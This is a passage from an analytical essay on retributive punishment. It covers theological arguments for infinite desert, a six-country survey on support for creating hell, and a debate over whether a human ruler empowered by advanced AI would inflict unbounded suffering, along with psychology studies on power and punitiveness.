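In *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man"), finished in 1098, Anselm of Canterbury asks his pupil Boso to imagine that God has forbidden him to look in a certain direction. Boso admits that he should not look there even to save all of creation, or an infinite number of worlds like it. Anselm concludes that anyone who disobeys God, however slightly, owes him more than everything in creation is worth. No one who is merely human can repay that debt, and God must punish anyone whose debt is not repaid. Anselm meant to explain why only someone both human and divine could repay it, but his reasoning sets no upper limit on what everyone else owes.

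Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, divided a serious sin into two parts. The sinner turns away from God, who is an infinite good, and towards something finite, such as money. The penalty has two corresponding parts. The loss of God is infinite, while the pain that goes with it is finite in intensity. The pain lasts for ever because the sinner has destroyed his own love of God and can't restore it, and he remains liable to punishment for as long as that damage lasts. After Aquinas died, his followers completed his *Summa Theologiae* from his earlier work, and the part they added contains another reason for eternal punishment. A creature can't feel infinitely intense pain, so an infinite punishment has to be infinite in length.

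The New England preacher Jonathan Edwards made the argument most clearly in the 1730s, in his sermon *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*. His argument is outlined below.

1. Breaking an obligation is worse the stronger the obligation is.
2. We are obliged to love and obey a being in proportion to how lovely, honourable and authoritative it is.
3. God is infinitely lovely, honourable and authoritative.
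4. Sin against God therefore breaks an infinite obligation and is infinitely bad.
5. Punishment should match the wrong, so sin deserves infinite punishment.

Edwards added that everlasting punishment is infinite and no more than infinite, so it doesn't exceed what the sinner deserves. A strict believer in proportionality could accept every step of this argument. The total punishment that a punisher thinks deserved is still *T* = *N* × *d*, but *T* is now infinite even when *N* is one, so he would never finish punishing, however much power he gained.

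### Objections to infinite desert

Many critics reject the idea that an offence is worse because its victim is greater. In Anselm's time, striking a lord was a graver crime than striking a peasant, but most modern courts would treat the two alike. Defenders reply that they mean differences of kind rather than social rank, and that almost everyone thinks it worse to kill a person than a dog. But a person who dies loses more than a dog does, and the same theologians say God can't lose anything. They then have to say that a wrong can be infinitely bad without harming its victim.

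The infinite distance between God and human beings that Edwards relied on may also reduce the sinner's blame, which would be a reason for leniency. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams imagined a parent who leaves a three-year-old in a room full of explosive gas, with a stove that has brightly coloured knobs, and tells the child not to touch them. If the child turns a knob, Adams thought, the parent is far more to blame than the child. She held that human beings understand God's commands and the consequences of breaking them about as poorly as the child understands gas.

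The argument also seems to make all sins equal. If any offence against God deserves infinite punishment, then a petty liar deserves as much as a mass murderer. A defender can answer that both suffer for ever but not equally badly. If someone suffers at intensity *i* for *t* years, his total suffering is

*d* = *i* × *t*.

When *t* is infinite, so is *d*, for any *i* above zero. The murderer could suffer a hundred times as intensely as the liar, which would keep the two punishments in proportion to each other, but both totals would still be infinite.

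An infinite punishment also can never be finished. After a million years, the sinner has suffered a finite amount and still has an infinite amount left to suffer. If justice requires the full punishment, justice is never done. Theologians face the puzzle of how God could be satisfied with such an arrangement. For the argument about duty, this is a case in which the duty can't be discharged even in principle.

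### Sinning in hell

Some theologians defend eternal punishment while holding that each sin deserves only a finite punishment. They argue that the damned go on sinning, through hatred of God or of one another, and so keep deserving more. Leibniz held in his *Theodicy* (1710) that the continuing wickedness of the damned was enough to justify their continuing pain, so there was no need to suppose that a sin is infinitely serious because it offends an infinite God.

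In terms of the earlier arithmetic, *d* stays finite and the number of offences grows. Suppose that a man arrives in hell deserving *D* years there, and that his sins during each year add another *q* years. If *q* is less than 1, he will leave after

*L* = *D* / (1 − *q*)

years. With *D* at 1,000, he stays for 2,000 years if *q* is 0.5 and for 10,000 years if it is 0.9. If *q* is 1 or more, he never leaves. The formula has the same form as the one for Soviet arrests that led to further arrests, and for the same reason, because punishment goes on producing offences to punish.

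The argument is weakest where it assumes that the damned never stop sinning. If God takes away their ability to repent, he is partly responsible for the sins he goes on punishing. If they can repent, some of them presumably will. Someone with a constant 1% chance of repenting each century would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of still being unrepentant after a thousand centuries. Over infinite time, that chance falls to zero, so the argument would support universal salvation instead.

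Defenders can reply that the chance of repenting falls over time, because bad habits harden. If it were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, about 98% of the damned would never repent. C. S. Lewis held a similar view, writing in *The Problem of Pain* (1940) that the doors of hell are "locked on the inside", so that the damned stay because they refuse to give up what keeps them there. But this account makes hell hardly a sentence at all, and it doesn't explain the many scriptural passages in which God condemns people for what they did on earth.

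### Annihilation, universal salvation and hells that end

Christians who reject eternal torment have two main alternatives. Annihilationists believe that God destroys the unsaved, in some versions after a period of punishment. Universalists believe that he eventually saves everyone. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, both doctrines are popular among laypeople and have wide support from scholars in many denominations. The catechism of the Catholic Church, the largest church, still affirms that hell is eternal.

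Annihilation ends suffering, but someone who believes that sinners deserve infinite punishment could still consider it a sufficient penalty, because losing an eternity of happiness is an infinite loss. Edwards rejected annihilation. To show that sinners must suffer forever, he needed the further claim that they must be conscious of their punishment.

Many universalists see punishment after death as a cure rather than as something deserved. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, compared the pain to a fire that refines gold, which has to burn for as long as any impurity remains. Lewis feared this kind of open-ended treatment from human experts. Gregory could accept it from God because he believed that God would certainly succeed and would then stop, a guarantee that human healers could not give.

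Buddhists and Hindus also describe hells, called Naraka, but people generally stay only until they have used up the bad karma that sent them there. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes these hells as less worrying than the Christian and Muslim ones because they are temporary and because the suffering is a natural consequence of wrongdoing rather than a punishment that God wants. The distinction between consequence and punishment is less clear than the difference in duration, since Buddhist and Hindu texts describe Yama, the lord of the dead, questioning or judging new arrivals, and wardens torturing them. The difference in duration has exceptions too, such as the thirteenth-century Hindu theologian Madhva's teaching that some souls suffer for ever.

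Even a finite *d* can be so large that no human would live long enough to fulfil the duty to punish. In the *Kokālika Sutta*, the Buddha says that the shortest of ten hells lasts longer than it would take to empty a cartload of sesame seeds by removing one seed every hundred years. Each of the other nine lasts twenty times as long as the one before, so a stay in the tenth is 20⁹, or 512 billion, times as long as a stay in the first.

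### The joy of the blessed

Aquinas thought that people in heaven would watch the punishment of the damned and rejoice. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes him as saying that the saints may see these sufferings so that their own happiness will be "more delightful to them", which sounds like sadism when taken alone.

The quotation leaves out a distinction that Aquinas considered essential. He says that the saints will rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, not in the suffering itself, which will cause their joy only indirectly. Edwards similarly said in another sermon that the saints take no pleasure in misery for its own sake.

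The difference between the two kinds of pleasure would show if actors convincingly played the damned. A sadist who was fooled would be content, but Aquinas's saints would have been deceived about what pleased them. His account therefore distinguishes duty from sadism, at least in theory.

It would be much harder to tell joy in justice from enjoyment of suffering in an actual spectator, who might sincerely say that he was rejoicing in justice while he enjoyed the screams. Two other features of the doctrine make this mixture more dangerous. Aquinas denied that the blessed would pity the damned, whereas the volunteers in the noise-blast experiments became gentler when they saw their opponent in pain. And since joy in heaven never fades, the blessed would never tire of what they saw. Their duty would never be finished either, though it would only require them to watch.

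### Judgment that belongs to God

Mainstream theology doesn't allow humans to carry out this punishment. In his letter to the Romans, Paul tells Christians not to take revenge, because vengeance belongs to God. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that both Christianity and Islam reserve this judgment to God alone, and that its authors know of no serious theologian who has advocated building a hell. Most theologians would probably call the idea blasphemous. Kant made a similar distinction when he limited human courts to finite penalties.

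A believer can think that a sinner deserves endless suffering and also that nobody on earth may inflict it. Premise 5, that many people believe in a duty to punish, is true only if many people don't hold the second belief. About 2.4 billion Christians and 2 billion Muslims belong to religions in which hell is a central doctrine, but those figures are little evidence of how many of them would want to run a hell themselves.

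The essay warns that some people might misread the doctrine, perhaps deliberately, to excuse their own sadism, and that others might try to make scripture come true. Its example is ISIS, which attached great importance to the Syrian town of Dabiq because a hadith (a reported saying of Muhammad) places a battle of the last days there. It speculates that someone with enough technology might likewise build a hell.

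The available evidence links belief in hell to harsher attitudes towards punishment on earth, although believers might be expected to be more relaxed about it if they leave eternal punishment to God. *Hell to Pay*, an analysis of a national sample of Americans, found that belief in Satan and hell was strongly associated with greater punitiveness, both in general and on the death penalty. *How Belief In Pure Evil Relates to Perceptions and Punishment* (Webster, 2026) reports that among 197 students, those who believed more strongly in pure evil wanted to punish a mass shooter more harshly, whether he was described as a devout Christian or a devout Muslim. These students also tended to see the shooter as less than human and to favour retribution. Neither result shows that the beliefs made people punitive, since punitive people may find hell and pure evil easier to believe in.

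### Asking people whether they would create hell

The survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, published in February 2026, asked about the step that theologians forbid. The researchers recruited 3,082 adults online in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 of them for the analysis. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale:

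- If there were no hell, or if it came to an end, people should create one "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- The participant would, if able, build a system to make "deserving people" suffer unbearable pain for ever.
- The world ought to have a system that does this to "deserving people".

People can easily agree with statements like these without thinking, so the researchers combined each one with two other questions. The first was how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, with answers from "Not at all" to "Forever". The second was what proportion of all people deserve unbearable pain forever, answered on a slider from 0% to 100%. The researchers called participants "consistent and concerning" if they agreed with a statement (5 or above), chose "Forever" and set the slider to at least 1%.

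The table gives the range of results across countries. The first two columns show the share of people who agreed with each statement, and the last two show the share who also met the other two conditions.

| Statement | Agreed: US, UK | Agreed: other four countries | All three conditions: US, UK, Pakistan | All three conditions: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
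| I would create a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| We should have a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |

If these figures are roughly right, the wish for unlimited punishment is a minority view in all six countries, but not a rare one. It doesn't seem to depend on believing in hell, since most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics. The essay's secular example is the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive, paralysed and in unending agony.

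Sapolsky also insists that he would never want to act on his fantasy. The survey can't be used to distinguish people who share it from people who would carry it out, because the questions were about a machine that nobody can build. The researchers suspect that many participants read quickly and took the question as a chance to express disapproval of evil people. Two of the statements refer to "deserving people", which assumes that somebody deserves unbearable pain for ever. A participant who agreed may have meant only that people should get what they deserve.

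### How far to trust the figures

Many participants contradicted themselves. In Pakistan, 51% of the people in the analysis agreed that we should create an eternal hell, but only 25% both agreed and thought that the most evil people should suffer for ever. About half of those who wanted an eternal hell therefore did not choose eternal suffering when asked how long it should last. Only 10.5% of the people in the analysis gave both answers and also said that at least 1% of humanity deserved eternal suffering. The researchers suggest that some participants who contradicted themselves may have thought of hell as a deterrent, which would work best if nobody ended up there.

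The researchers also excluded almost two-thirds of the original participants. To stay in, participants had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered honestly and give a believable age. Their answers to the question about unbearable pain and to an earlier one, about what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, also had to total no more than 110%. Only 13% of the Pakistani participants met all the conditions, the lowest share in any country. Stricter rules, which left 748 people, produced similar but slightly less retributive results.

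The remaining samples are small. If the six countries had contributed equally, each would have had about 180 people, and a result of 12% could be off by five percentage points in either direction by chance alone. The participants were also not typical of their countries. Among Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, 39% were atheists or agnostics. The figure was about 14% among those recruited through another site, Positly, which is much closer to the results of representative surveys. The British and American results came from Prolific and the other four from Positly, so some of the difference between countries may be due to the website used. Translation could also have changed the meaning of the questions.

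Among the Chinese participants who passed the survey's attention checks, a quarter said that at least 10% of all people deserve unbearable pain for ever. Dai, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that the corresponding figure in the supplementary tables was 58%. He thought this so implausible that the researchers must have mixed up the results, or many participants must have answered at random. The researchers replied that he was looking at the unfiltered data, which included people who had failed the attention checks.

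Dai accepted the correction but argued that if the Chinese participants had been so much less careful than the British and American ones, those who passed the checks were probably less careful too. He suggested estimating how careless each person had been, for instance from how quickly they answered. The researchers said they hadn't recorded response times for individual questions, and that the alternatives required assumptions they didn't accept. They also argued that people answering at random would seldom meet all three conditions.

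A rough calculation supports this last point. Someone choosing at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a statement, a 1 in 11 chance of picking "Forever" from the eleven durations, and a 99% chance of setting the slider to 1% or more. The chance of doing all three is about 4%. Even if a third of the remaining participants had answered at random, they would have added little more than one percentage point to each result.

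Careless answers aren't always random, however. A person who hurries through a survey by choosing the last option every time would agree strongly, pick "Forever" and push the slider to the top, and so meet all three conditions. The researchers' rule about answers that add up would have caught him only if he had pushed both sliders to the top.

The researchers added that the combined results stayed much the same when they dropped the attention checks and included everyone who had reached the questions, so they didn't produce the figures by choosing convenient exclusions. But the similarity raises some doubt about the answers, because people who fail attention checks should answer differently from people who pass. Either the three conditions had already removed most careless participants, or the checks had failed to catch them. Another suggestion on the forum was to interview the people who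 consistently supported eternal punishment and see whether they would change their minds. That would be a better test than further filtering, because it would show whether they held the view before anyone asked them about it.

### Sadism, fanaticism and support for hell

The survey also measured sadism, using a questionnaire that the researchers chose because none of its items mention people who deserve to suffer. Sadism had a correlation of 0.25 with wanting to create hell, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This suggests that sadism and moralized punishment are not entirely separate motives.

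Support for creating hell also correlated with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). The strongest correlation (0.37) was with the view that society should always follow the participant's core principles, whether or not other people agree. Participants were also more likely to support creating hell if they claimed to do more for their religion than any other follower (0.34) or believed that some sources of knowledge are always correct and should never be doubted (0.32). Those who dehumanized others were somewhat more likely to want hell (0.21).

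Support for hell is almost as strongly linked to sadism as to the fanaticism item with the weakest link, so this sample doesn't show a clean split between the torturer and the official. Yet the overlap with sadism is modest. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.25 would mean that about 58% of people with above-average support for hell were also above average in sadism. For the strongest fanaticism item, the figure would be 63%. Most of the difference between people who want hell and people who don't must come from something other than sadism or any single fanatical belief.

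Some of these correlations may come from the way people answer surveys. Participants who tend to agree with whatever they read will score higher on the questions about hell, sadism and fanaticism, which would make the motives look more closely connected than they are. If the researchers calculated the correlations across all six countries together, differences between countries in how readily people agree with statements could have the same effect.

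The results fit both accounts that critics of retribution have given. Some supporters of hell may be sadists who like the idea that cruelty is permitted, and others may hate cruelty but believe that hell is required for justice. To separate them, researchers could ask whether people would still want hell to exist if nobody could ever watch it or hear about it. Sadists should lose some interest, while people who care only about what wrongdoers deserve should not.

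### How fanaticism could remove the limits

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that most people limit both whom they want to punish and how severely, so it does not claim that ordinary retribution leads to hell. It argues that some forms of fanaticism could remove both limits. A fanatic may count everyone who rejects his ideology as guilty, which raises *N*, and may regard them as beyond redemption, which raises *d*.

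Religious texts can support a wish to punish without limit, both in the number of people and in how long each suffers. The essay cites two hadiths in which about a hundred or a thousand people go to hell for each one who goes to paradise. Applied to the eight billion people now alive, the lower ratio would condemn all but about 80 million. Someone who took those numbers literally, and also believed that each of the damned deserved to suffer for ever, would have no limit on either. Many Muslims read such texts differently, and the essay notes the emphasis on divine mercy in Sufism, Islam's mystical tradition.

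Judging by the survey, ordinary views of desert may be less restrained than the essay suggests. More than half of the participants said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7%. One percent of the world's population is about 80 million people, a group far larger than the worst murderers and tyrants. But only 18–19% of the British and American participants chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should actually suffer. Many people may believe in unlimited desert without wanting anyone to act on it, either because they leave judgment to God or because they recoil from the thought.

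It is also hard to show that fanaticism removes the limits on the wish to punish. The researchers acknowledge that the wish for eternal punishment could itself be called fanatical, since it takes great certainty to favour something so extreme and irreversible. By that definition, anyone who wants unlimited punishment is a fanatic, and the survey only counted such people. The claim is informative only if fanaticism means something else, such as refusing to doubt one's beliefs, and people who become fanatical in that sense later want more punishment. A single survey can't show this because each person answers only once. Researchers would have to follow the same people as they joined or left fanatical movements, and ask them each time how many people deserved to suffer and for how long.

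## A ruler with unlimited means

People who want wrongdoers to suffer forever can't make that happen today, because prisoners die, guards cost money, and even Stalin needed officials willing to carry out his orders. Premise 6, that moralized punishment can grow with the punisher's power, matters most for a ruler who no longer faces these limits.

Nobody has ever held unlimited power. Some writers think advanced AI could give it to someone, because a ruler whose machines did all the work would no longer need soldiers, taxpayers or jailers. These writers disagree about what he would do with it.

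### A dictator's extrapolated volition

Habryka (2026) takes a hopeful view in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong that started a long argument in the comments. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want after long, informed reflection. "Coherent" mainly concerns combining the wishes of many people, so it hardly applies to one man.

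Suppose a diner orders the fish without knowing it has gone off. He wants the fish, but his extrapolated volition is for another dish, because he would order that if he knew. Habryka imagines Putin revising all his wishes in this way. In this scenario, Putin has everything he needs and no rivals to fear. He can learn any fact, see the result of any experiment, and make himself wiser and more intelligent.

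Habryka thinks that almost anyone in this position, including Putin, would want a world full of happy people whose lives we would recognize as human. He sets a low standard, since he compares this outcome with an empty universe or one shaped by an AI with inhuman values. But he also argues that a dictator who could never lose power would have no need to buy off cronies, crush rivals or fake elections, which dictators now have to do to stay in power, whether or not they enjoy it. If he is right, premise 6 is wrong at the extreme, because absolute power would remove a common motive for punishing people.

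### Bob and his copies

Habryka's most important argument is that a ruler's hatred is directed at particular people. He accepts that some rulers might use their power to torture their enemies forever. A ruler who hates a man called Bob could keep Bob in agony on Earth, and one with thousands of enemies could do the same to all of them. But to do more harm than all the good in a civilization spread across the stars, the ruler would have to create new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob. He would do so only if he thought that hurting a copy was a way of hurting Bob, and that hurting more copies hurt Bob more.

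In the notation used earlier, this ruler thinks his enemies deserve unlimited suffering, so *d* is infinite, but *N*, the number of people he thinks deserve it, stays in the thousands. More power lets him catch all of these people and keep them alive, but it doesn't add to their number.

Habryka admits that some minds might want the trillions of copies, but he thinks this would take fanatical devotion to a belief system, and that people so devoted can't do the demanding work of holding power. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the career of Himmler, who ran the SS for sixteen years and regarded himself as a moralist.

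The argument also works better for personal enemies than for categories of people. A ruler who hates traitors has no fixed list of targets, and Soviet officials showed how far such a category can widen. Even if the number of victims stayed in the thousands, some readers would not be reassured. One commenter would rather have no future than a paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows. But that disagreement is about how much suffering matters and doesn't affect whether suffering grows with power.

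### Whether hatred would survive reflection

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, doubts that reflection would remove the wish for hell. Habryka expects a religious zealot to give it up if he learns that his religion is false. Ruthenis replies that a wish may outlive the belief that produced it. Someone who first wanted hell because God commanded it may come to see it as part of a just world, and so still want it after losing his faith. The survey of six countries gives this some support, since it found people who wanted an eternal hell even in countries where most people are atheists or agnostics. A third commenter thought a ruler with godlike power might not notice a conflict. If he had believed that a god may send people to hell, and now considered himself a god, he could go on wanting hell.

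It may matter whether the ruler wants something because it feels good. One commenter separates things people would stop wanting to do if they no longer enjoyed them, such as watching films, from things they would still want to do, such as looking after their children. He puts dominating others for enjoyment in the first group, where a convincing fake could satisfy the wish. The retributive official's wish to punish belongs in the second group, since he would keep it even if punishing gave him no pleasure.

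Hatred could also shape the reflection that is supposed to correct it. A commenter describes a man so obsessed with Bob that the mere thought of him is infuriating. He puts Bob through the worst torture possible, then is enraged that Bob isn't suffering even more. Since he can't increase Bob's pain, he starts making copies of Bob. Each new copy relieves his anger only slightly and briefly.

This man differs from both the torturer and the official. He gets relief rather than pleasure, much like the addict in the opponent-process account of sadism, and he has no idea of a deserved amount of suffering at which he should stop. Habryka replies that such a man is caught in a dysfunctional loop that he would probably not endorse on reflection. But the man might foresee that calm reflection would lead him to show Bob mercy. If he mainly wants Bob to suffer, he has a reason to reflect only in ways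 that protect that wish.

Neither side can settle this, because nobody has specified how the extrapolation would work. A procedure that begins by healing the man's anger could reach the opposite result from one that begins by asking him which of his wishes he wants to keep. A critic in the comments concludes that the post depends more on the unspecified procedure than on anyone's psychology.

### Sadists who don't get bored

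Habryka's argument about Bob doesn't cover a ruler who wants cruelty itself. A commenter suggests that people who enjoy torture would find as much depth and variety in it as others find in art. We wouldn't expect an art lover with unlimited means to be content with existing paintings, and a sadist might likewise keep inventing new kinds of cruelty, or even new kinds of goodness to destroy. This counts against premise 1's claim that the sadist gets bored, because a sadist bored with one cruelty would have a reason to try another.

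Another commenter pointed to real cases in which people blackmailed children online into hurting themselves, made crueller demands each time, and told one another how much they enjoyed it. Habryka concedes that an active wish to torture is a harder problem for his argument than hatred of particular people. He answers that the wish is extremely rare, even among powerful people in authoritarian states, and puts the chance that Putin has it at about 3%. He says that when he traces reports of such rulers to their source, he nearly always finds propaganda. His argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2, that strong sadists are few, and a 3% chance may be too high for anyone who thinks the outcome would be worse than extinction.

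Habryka also argues that a ruler who wanted people only as admirers or as enemies to defeat would end up with beings designed for that purpose, which probably could not suffer. He compares them with the ideal cow for meat production, which would be a mindless mass of growing muscle and fat. One reader noticed that he applies this reasoning only to bad wishes. If a ruler who wants submission would settle for beings that only seem to submit, one who wants happy subjects might settle for beings that only seem happy. A sadist who enjoys cruelty only when he believes the pain is real, like Chester's noise-blasters, might not accept beings that only seem to suffer unless somebody deceived him.

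### Rulers who don't reflect

Zach Stein-Perlman worries that Putin would not reflect well at all, and suggests tentatively that this might be true even if Putin controlled an AI that did whatever he asked. People dislike changing their minds, and they may ignore advice that implies they are bad. Habryka finds this hard to believe, because a competent man with centuries to live would surely want to become more intelligent. But a ruler could become more intelligent without questioning his values, and might use his new abilities to make sure those values never changed.

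If so, a ruler's present wishes are a better guide than his extrapolated ones, and absolute power may make his present wishes worse. A commenter says that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal once nobody could restrain them. Another argues that Stalin's paranoia helped him prevent coups, so it would not have disappeared when the danger did. But the Soviet state later grew far more powerful without repeating executions on the scale of the Great Terror. Habryka says he is defending only a ruler who has good advice from a capable AI, and that things would go less sensibly in most cases where someone like Putin took control.

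A ruler may also want power without wanting anyone to suffer. In a separate online discussion, a researcher who worked on the survey on hell distinguished fanatics from pure conquerors. A pure conqueror may kill millions of people to build an empire, but he would have no reason to want endless suffering, even for the people he defeated, because he gains nothing from their pain once they submit. He should also be open to bargaining.

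Genghis Khan, the usual example, shows how blurred the distinction can be. The early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions, which suggests that its conquests were not ideological. Yet some historians think Genghis came to believe that Heaven had granted him the world and that anyone who denied this was an enemy. A conqueror who believes this has begun to treat resistance as a moral offence. Ruthenis adds that a purely selfish ruler might not build a large civilization. He might instead store resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court at his mercy. The world would then contain about as much terror as happiness.

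Habryka doubts that there are many fanatics to worry about. He objects that *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people whom no evidence could move, then counts hundreds of millions of people as fanatics because they support violence for a cause. He says most of them would soften if the people around them did. His criticism of the description seems right, but it is less reassuring about a ruler, who can choose the people around him.

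### A numerical illustration

A simple model shows what it would take for a wish to stop at some small number and what it would take for it to grow without limit. The commenters often talk as if these were the only two possibilities. The model's numbers are invented, except for the world's population and the 1% figure from the survey.

Suppose that a sadist inflicts *x* units of suffering and gets a benefit of

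*B* = 100 × ln(1 + *x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. His enjoyment has diminishing returns. The first unit is worth about 69 to him and the hundredth only about 1. If each unit costs him *c*, he will continue until the next one costs as much as it is worth, which happens when 100/(1 + *x*) = *c*. He therefore chooses

*x* = 100/*c* − 1.

At a cost of 10 per unit, he inflicts 9 units. If better technology reduces the cost to 0.1, he inflicts 999. His benefit triples, from about 230 to 691, but his victims suffer 111 times as much. His spending rises only from 90 to 99.9. As the cost approaches zero, *x* rises without limit, so a sadist who enjoys each act less than the one before can still cause any amount of suffering if the cost per unit is low enough.

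He would stop only if he reached full satiation, the point at which more suffering is worth nothing to him. Suppose a second sadist gets the same benefit as he does from the first 50 units of suffering and none from any beyond that. The second sadist never inflicts more than 50 units, even when he could do so without giving anything up.

Now suppose a retributivist believes 20 people deserve 10 units each. In the earlier notation, *N* = 20 and *d* = 10, so he stops at *N* × *d* = 200 units. He regards punishing them as a duty and will spend up to 1,000 on it.

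| Cost per unit | Sadist with no satiation point | Sadist satiated at 50 | Retributivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 999 | 50 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 9,999 | 50 | 200 |

With these numbers, when punishment is expensive, the retributivist inflicts eleven times as much suffering as either sadist, because he will make sacrifices for his duty. When it is cheap, the sadist with no satiation point inflicts far more than the retributivist. The retributivist is therefore more dangerous than this sadist in a poor state and less dangerous in a rich one, which is the reverse of what premise 6 suggests.

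The retributivist can go beyond 200 only if he finds more offenders or thinks that each deserves more. The effect would be largest if he thought they deserved unlimited punishment. Many participants in the survey on hell thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a ruler who condemned 1% would make about 80 million people suffer without end.

The number of victims would also depend on whether he judged only people alive today or future people too. If humanity grew to eight trillion and he still condemned 1%, he would have 80 billion victims without creating copies of anyone. The belief that people like Bob deserve hell, unlike hatred of Bob himself, applies to everyone like him who is ever born.

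A retributivist should be pleased if crime disappears, but Ruthenis is unsure whether every zealot would be. He says some believers in hell may feel that a world without people burning there is incomplete, though one might expect them to prefer a world in which nobody deserves to go there.

### How a little power affects punishment

Psychologists have tested whether people punish more harshly when they feel more powerful, though they can't give anyone unlimited means. In *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace*, Wiltermuth and Flynn (2012) propose that power makes people punish more harshly by giving them "moral clarity", a sense of certainty about whether an act is right or wrong.

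In the first study, 49 working adults read about six dilemmas at work, such as whether to lie to colleagues to keep a friend's secret, and said whether the person had acted ethically. Beforehand, some spent six minutes writing about a time when they had power over someone, while others wrote about the previous day. The first group answered "it depends" 0.84 times on average, compared with 1.54 times for the second. The first group wasn't clearly more likely to approve or to disapprove, so feeling powerful seems to have made people more certain without changing their values.

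The next two studies linked certainty to harsher punishment. In the first, which had 48 participants, people who were generally surer of their moral judgments recommended harsher punishments, but this association appeared only after the researchers controlled for several other traits. In the second, 141 people rearranged jumbled sentences and then recommended how long to ban dishonest volunteers from a laboratory. Those whose sentences contained words such as "certain" recommended bans about 15% longer.

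The fourth study tested the whole chain of causes on 100 students. The researchers randomly assigned them to be managers or builders, and told them that the managers would direct and evaluate the builders in building a puzzle. An actor posing as a student then received a five-dollar note instead of a one-dollar note. Once the experimenter had left the room, the actor announced the mistake with delight and kept the money. Each student later helped choose a task for the actor from six options, which ranged from very dull (1.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) to very interesting (6.7).

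Managers gave the actor duller tasks than builders did, with average ratings of 4.75 and 5.70. The two groups did not clearly differ when the actor had received the correct pay. Managers were surer of their judgment of what he had done (5.28 against 4.30 out of 7), though they didn't consider it more immoral. This greater certainty statistically accounted for part of their severity.

Several of these results only just reached statistical significance. The students also rated their certainty after choosing the task, so some may have claimed to be certain to justify a harsh choice. Both groups rated the act as only slightly immoral, at about 2.5 out of 7, and it is odd that being more certain of such a mild judgment would make anyone harsher. Wiltermuth and Flynn point out that a boring task is a much milder punishment than dismissal or a criminal charge, and that powerful people may overlook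 an offence that benefits them.

A later paper, *Power, moral clarity and punishment severity*, found the same pattern among 250 government officials in Pakistan. Officials with a stronger sense of power favoured harsher punishment, and moral clarity helped explain the link, but only among officials who scored high on hypocrisy. This extends the finding to people with real authority, though it doesn't show that power made them harsh. Harsh people may be more likely to reach such posts or to feel powerful in them.

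*Why leaders punish* reports, across nine studies, that power made people rely more on deterrence as a reason for punishing, but not on the wish to give offenders what they deserve, apparently because powerful people trust others less. In a doctoral thesis on the same subject, Mooijman links this reliance on deterrence to leaders' wish to keep their power. He also finds that people comply less with rules when a leader justifies punishment as a deterrent, because they feel distrusted. A leader who does this could therefore cause some of the disobedience he later punishes.

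This is awkward for premise 6 as an argument about duty. If power mostly increases the wish to deter, the motive it increases should disappear once nobody can threaten the ruler, as Habryka expects. That is only partly reassuring, because a ruler may still feel distrust when he has no reason to.

These studies compare only modest differences in power. A manager who is somewhat harsher than a builder may become no harsher when he runs the whole company. In the model's terms, the experiments suggest that power can raise *d*, the amount each offender seems to deserve, but they can't show whether *d* ever stops rising as power increases.

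### Sentences longer than a lifetime

In 2013 a British court sentenced the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka to at least thirty years in prison for his murder, after they had starved, beaten and half drowned him. The philosopher Rebecca Roache considered the sentence "almost laughably inadequate". Roache, in *Enhanced punishment*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, asked whether technology could make such punishments more severe without making them inhumane. She discussed four possibilities:

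- Drugs or treatments that stop ageing could let a prisoner serve several hundred years.
- A computer could run a copy of the prisoner's mind a million times faster than normal, so that it would experience a 1,000-year sentence in about eight and a half hours.
- Prisons could make time seem to pass more slowly, using what psychologists know about emotion, attention and drugs.
- Robots could replace human guards, whose safety and comfort currently depend on keeping prisoners fairly content.

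The robots bear on premise 4, that people can delegate the duty to punish. Human guards have to live with the prisoners' anger, which gives the prison a practical reason to treat them decently, and robots would remove that reason. Roache herself had serious doubts about copying minds, because the copy might not be the criminal. If the method did work, its effect would depend heavily on whether the punishment was finite. A ruler who thought a murderer deserved 1,000 years could finish by the evening and let him go, but one who thought a thousand enemies deserved to suffer for ever could put them through a billion years of suffering between them every calendar year. Habryka's ruler could then cause enormous suffering without adding anyone to his list.

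Longer lives might not make punishment harsher. One of Roache's readers noted that most prisoners prefer life in prison to execution, so extending their lives could be a favour. Roache later accepted that it isn't obvious whether a 300-year sentence would be harsher than a 30-year one.

Another reader objected to premise 6 as a whole. If Britain wanted its worst criminals to suffer as much as their victims, it could already use whips, racks and starvation, which need no new technology. It doesn't, because people think it wrong for the state to inflict so much suffering on anyone. Roache replied that there may be room for harsher punishments that still fall short of torture, and that technology could help provide them.

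The post attracted much more attention in March 2014, after the online magazine Aeon interviewed her. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* quotes her telling Aeon that some terrible crimes call for a very long punishment, and that many offenders "seem to get out of that punishment by dying". The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, called the idea a "cartoon supervillain proposal". A reply on the Oxford blog, *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, also interpreted her as approving of such technology.

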